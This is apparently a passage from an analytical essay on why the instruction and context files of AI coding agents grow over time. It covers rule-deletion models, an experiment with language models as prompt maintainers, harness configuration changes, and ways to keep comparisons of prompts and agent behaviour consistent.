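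If a team adds 6 rules per commit and 74.5% of them are never deleted, its file would have about 447 permanent rules after 100 commits, plus about seven recent ones that later commits would delete. Six is realistic because Chakrabarti found a net gain of 4.7 instructions per commit outside rewrites, which implies about 6.3 additions per commit (4.7/0.745). If the team instead deleted 3% of its rules at every commit, whatever their age, the file would level off at about 200 rules.

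In the formula, the team adds rules at a constant rate, and the total rises because most of the old rules stay. The formula has no term for a growing wish to control the agent.

### Other explanations for the growth

Chakrabarti tested four other explanations against the histories:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What he found |
|---|---|---|
| Rules go out of date | People delete older rules more often | They delete them less often |
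| The project moves on to other concerns | People delete older rules more often, whoever wrote them | They delete them less often, and writers delete their own rules 1.33 times as often as other people do |
| Poor rules go early and good ones remain | A particular curve, based on rules of varying quality | The curve fits worse than a constant rate of deletion |
| Maintainers spread a fixed effort over a growing file | The number of deletions stays flat as the file grows | Deletions rise with file size, though less than proportionally |

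He concludes that only forgetting fits the data, but his case against the third explanation, that rules vary in quality, is weaker than it looks. With a second estimation method, the curve for varying quality fits almost as well as his own (0.54 against 0.66, where 1 is a perfect fit). He also assumed that quality varies in one particular way. A simpler assumption is that a quarter of new rules are mistakes, and that the team deletes a fifth of the remaining mistakes at each commit and deliberately keeps everything else. This produces nearly the same curve as forgetting.

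| Commits since the rule was added | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of deletion in Chakrabarti's model | 5.8% | 4.6% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| Chance of deletion if a quarter are mistakes | 5.0% | 4.2% | 2.4% | 0.9% |

In the second row, the team forgets nothing, and the growing file contains the rules it wants. Chakrabarti didn't test this version. Writers delete their own rules more often than rules written by others, which is some evidence for forgetting, but they may also feel freer to delete what they wrote themselves. We therefore can't tell from deletion rates alone whether growth reflects neglect or intention.

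### An experiment with recorded reasons

Chakrabarti tested forgetting more directly by using language models as maintainers. He took tasks from IFEval, a benchmark whose formatting requirements a program can check, and hid the requirements. In each round, one model answered using the current instructions, and a program checked the answer against two of the hidden requirements. A second model, with no memory of earlier rounds, received vague complaints such as "the response has the wrong number of sentences" and could add or delete instructions. In one condition, the second model also attached a comment to each instruction, recording the failure behind it and what earlier maintainers had ruled out. Later maintainers could read these comments, but the model answering the task couldn't.

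After 51 rounds on 184 tasks, prompts without comments had an average of 6.6 instructions and prompts with comments had 2.2, the same as the original tasks. The answers met 44.0% of the checked requirements in both conditions, so tripling the number of instructions did not produce more of the wanted behaviour. The extra instructions may still have restricted the answers in ways that nobody checked.

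Comments may also encourage deletion regardless of their content. In shorter runs, maintainers who read comments from unrelated tasks kept their prompts just as short as maintainers who read the relevant ones, but the share of requirements the answers met was 5.1 percentage points lower. The right reasons seem to help maintainers choose which instructions to delete.

Prompts grow more when more capable models maintain them. Without comments, prompts maintained by Claude Haiku 4.5 had 1.7 times as many instructions as the original tasks after 15 rounds, and those maintained by Claude Opus 5 had 6.7 times as many. If teams have stronger models maintain their context files, the files could grow faster even if nobody on the team wants more control.

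The experiment is evidence that forgetting can cause growth, but not that it caused the growth on GitHub. The tasks needed only two or three instructions, and the 51-round test ran once. The study is a single-author preprint. The author used AI tools to write the experiment and analysis code and first drafts of the text, and says he checked all of it. Independent researchers could start by checking the matching program, because every lifetime depends on it. It performed well on a hand-checked sample, but the sample had only 50 version changes. The results don't cover system prompts or instructions in other languages.

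### Forgotten rules that still apply

Even if neglect explains most of the growth, the agent may still have less freedom, because it can't distinguish a forgotten rule from one the team cares about. According to Xu and Wu, Claude Code precedes the context file with a statement that the file's instructions override any default behaviour and that the model must follow them exactly. This statement applies equally to a rule from two years ago and one from yesterday, which helps explain why the agents in their tests usually followed outdated conventions. For example, the line "Use print() for progress messages" is phrased as a command even though it describes how the code used to be written.

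When instructions grow because nobody removes old rules, written and actual constraint can therefore increase while intended constraint stays the same. A forgotten rule that forbids something no other rule does takes options away from the agent, including some the team would now gladly allow. Actual constraint will usually increase less than the rule count, since some of the old rules repeat or contradict others and agents may follow a smaller share of a longer list.

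A team could estimate how many of its old rules it still wants by taking a random sample and asking whether it would add each one today. If it would add 30 of 40, about three quarters of the old rules still reflect what the team intends. The team could then run the agent with and without the other ten to see whether they affect its behaviour.

### When the text gets shorter

Removing a rule from an agent's instructions doesn't always give the agent more freedom. Suppose the shop deletes its seven-word refund cap. The table shows four possible reasons for the deletion and how each affects a $200 order.

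| Reason for deleting the cap | What the agent may refund | What it does refund |
|---|---|---|
| The payment system now rejects refunds above $50 | $0 to $50 | $0 to $50 |
| The new model never refunds more than $50 anyway | $0 to $200 | $0 to $50 |
| The cap is now in a separate file that the agent opens for every refund | $0 to $50 | $0 to $50, if it follows the cap |
| The shop trusts the agent to decide | $0 to $200 | Possibly any amount |

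The main text loses seven words in every case, but only the last reason is a decision to give the agent more discretion.

For *Harness Engineering* (2026), Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues examined the source code of eleven coding harnesses in July 2026, including eight they had also examined in April. They conclude that rules about behaviour are moving from prompts into configuration settings, which the program enforces.

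Barbaste and colleagues' main example is the rule that an agent mustn't commit code unless the user asks. By July, Mistral Vibe had replaced its ban with instructions on how to commit, and Codex's prompt for its newest models no longer mentioned commits. In their summary, Barbaste and colleagues say Codex replaced the rule with a setting. But in their detailed account, they say the setting only affected how commits credited the agent, and that Codex had stopped using it by July. The rule had been removed from the prompt without reappearing elsewhere. A better example of control through configuration is that companies can now impose limits in Codex that users and individual projects can't override.

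Barbaste and colleagues suggest that prompts become thinner as models absorb the norms. They read the code but didn't run the agents, so they can't say whether Codex now commits without permission more often. Researchers also can't rely on a prompt's description of what the software enforces. According to OpenCode's description of its editing tool, an edit will fail if the agent hasn't read the file first, but Barbaste and colleagues found no such check in the tool's code.

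Developers have also shortened prompts because newer models need less guidance. When Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, the system prompt shrank from 188 lines to 169. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes*, an outside developer's comparison of the versions, suggests that some quick fixes had become part of the model's own behaviour. The tool definitions lost 88 lines and gained 70, so they shrank by only 18.

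In July 2026, Anthropic announced a much larger cut, of over 80%, to Claude Code's system prompt. In The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, Tariq Shihipar of Anthropic's technical staff says that examples "tend to constrain" the newest models, which are more imaginative than the examples, and that Anthropic now tries to steer these models through context instead of hard rules. In a transcript published by Willison, the Claude Code team likewise says it no longer recommends adding examples to the system prompt for such models.

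These statements partly support the length claim, because Anthropic removed some text to give the model more room. They also show that rule counts can miss such changes. An example forbids nothing, so deleting it leaves the number of rules unchanged even if the model's behaviour becomes more varied. But nobody can convert the 80% into a change in discretion without knowing how much of the deleted text was examples, how much was rules the model no longer needed and how much was rules Anthropic no longer wanted.

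A rewrite can make a file both shorter and stricter. Microsoft recommends replacing a list of twenty formatting preferences with one instruction to run the formatting program, which enforces them. It also recommends replacing "handle errors appropriately" with a 19-word rule that assigns an exact error code to each of three kinds of failure. Making both changes could shorten the file considerably and leave the agent fewer choices.

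Shortening a file doesn't necessarily make an agent follow the remaining rules more closely. Chakrabarti gave an agent tasks from 11 projects, using each project's context file from before and after a wholesale rewrite that cut the average number of instructions from 111 to 27. Two language models judged the answers against the rules in the rewritten file. The agent met 42.1% of the applicable rules with the old file and 37.5% with the new one. With so few projects and only one run, the difference may be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that cutting a file improves compliance.

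### Keeping a series comparable

A time series of instruction lengths should draw on one source of text. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) compared five prompts published by Anthropic with leaked versions for the same releases and found the leaked texts five to eight times as long. The leaked texts came from community collections and may not be exact, but a series that switched from published to leaked prompts would show a large increase even if Anthropic had changed nothing. The method of capture also has to stay the same, since Paixão and colleagues recorded a 74% drop in the size of Claude Code's request that reversed a day later.

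The series should include every file that a rule could move to, or moving a rule will look like deleting it. Researchers should mark wholesale rewrites as separate events and report the median change alongside the average. For each period, they should check the commit messages for the reasons behind the changes and count additions and removals separately, because the two can nearly cancel out.

Comparing behaviour over time also requires keeping the model, harness, settings, permissions and tasks the same. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran one model with 35 successive releases of a harness. Token use per task rose by over 70%, with no significant gain in the share of tasks solved. Settings can matter as much. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 took an average of 31.3 actions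 in Claude Code at low reasoning effort and 54.4 at extra-high effort. Neither token use nor the number of actions measures discretion, but both changed for reasons that a comparison of instruction texts could miss.

Developers often change the prompt and the model together, as Anthropic did. A researcher can separate the two effects by running both the old and new prompts on both the old and new models. The table gives invented counts of distinct plans over 20 runs of one task.

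| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old text | 4 | 2 |
| New text | 7 | 4 |

The new text increased the number of plans followed on both models, but the new model followed fewer plans than the old one with either text. These effects cancelled out, so the old model with the old text and the new model with the new text both followed 4 plans. To separate the effects, the researcher has to run the old model before its vendor withdraws it, and needs an exact copy of the old text, including the tool definitions.
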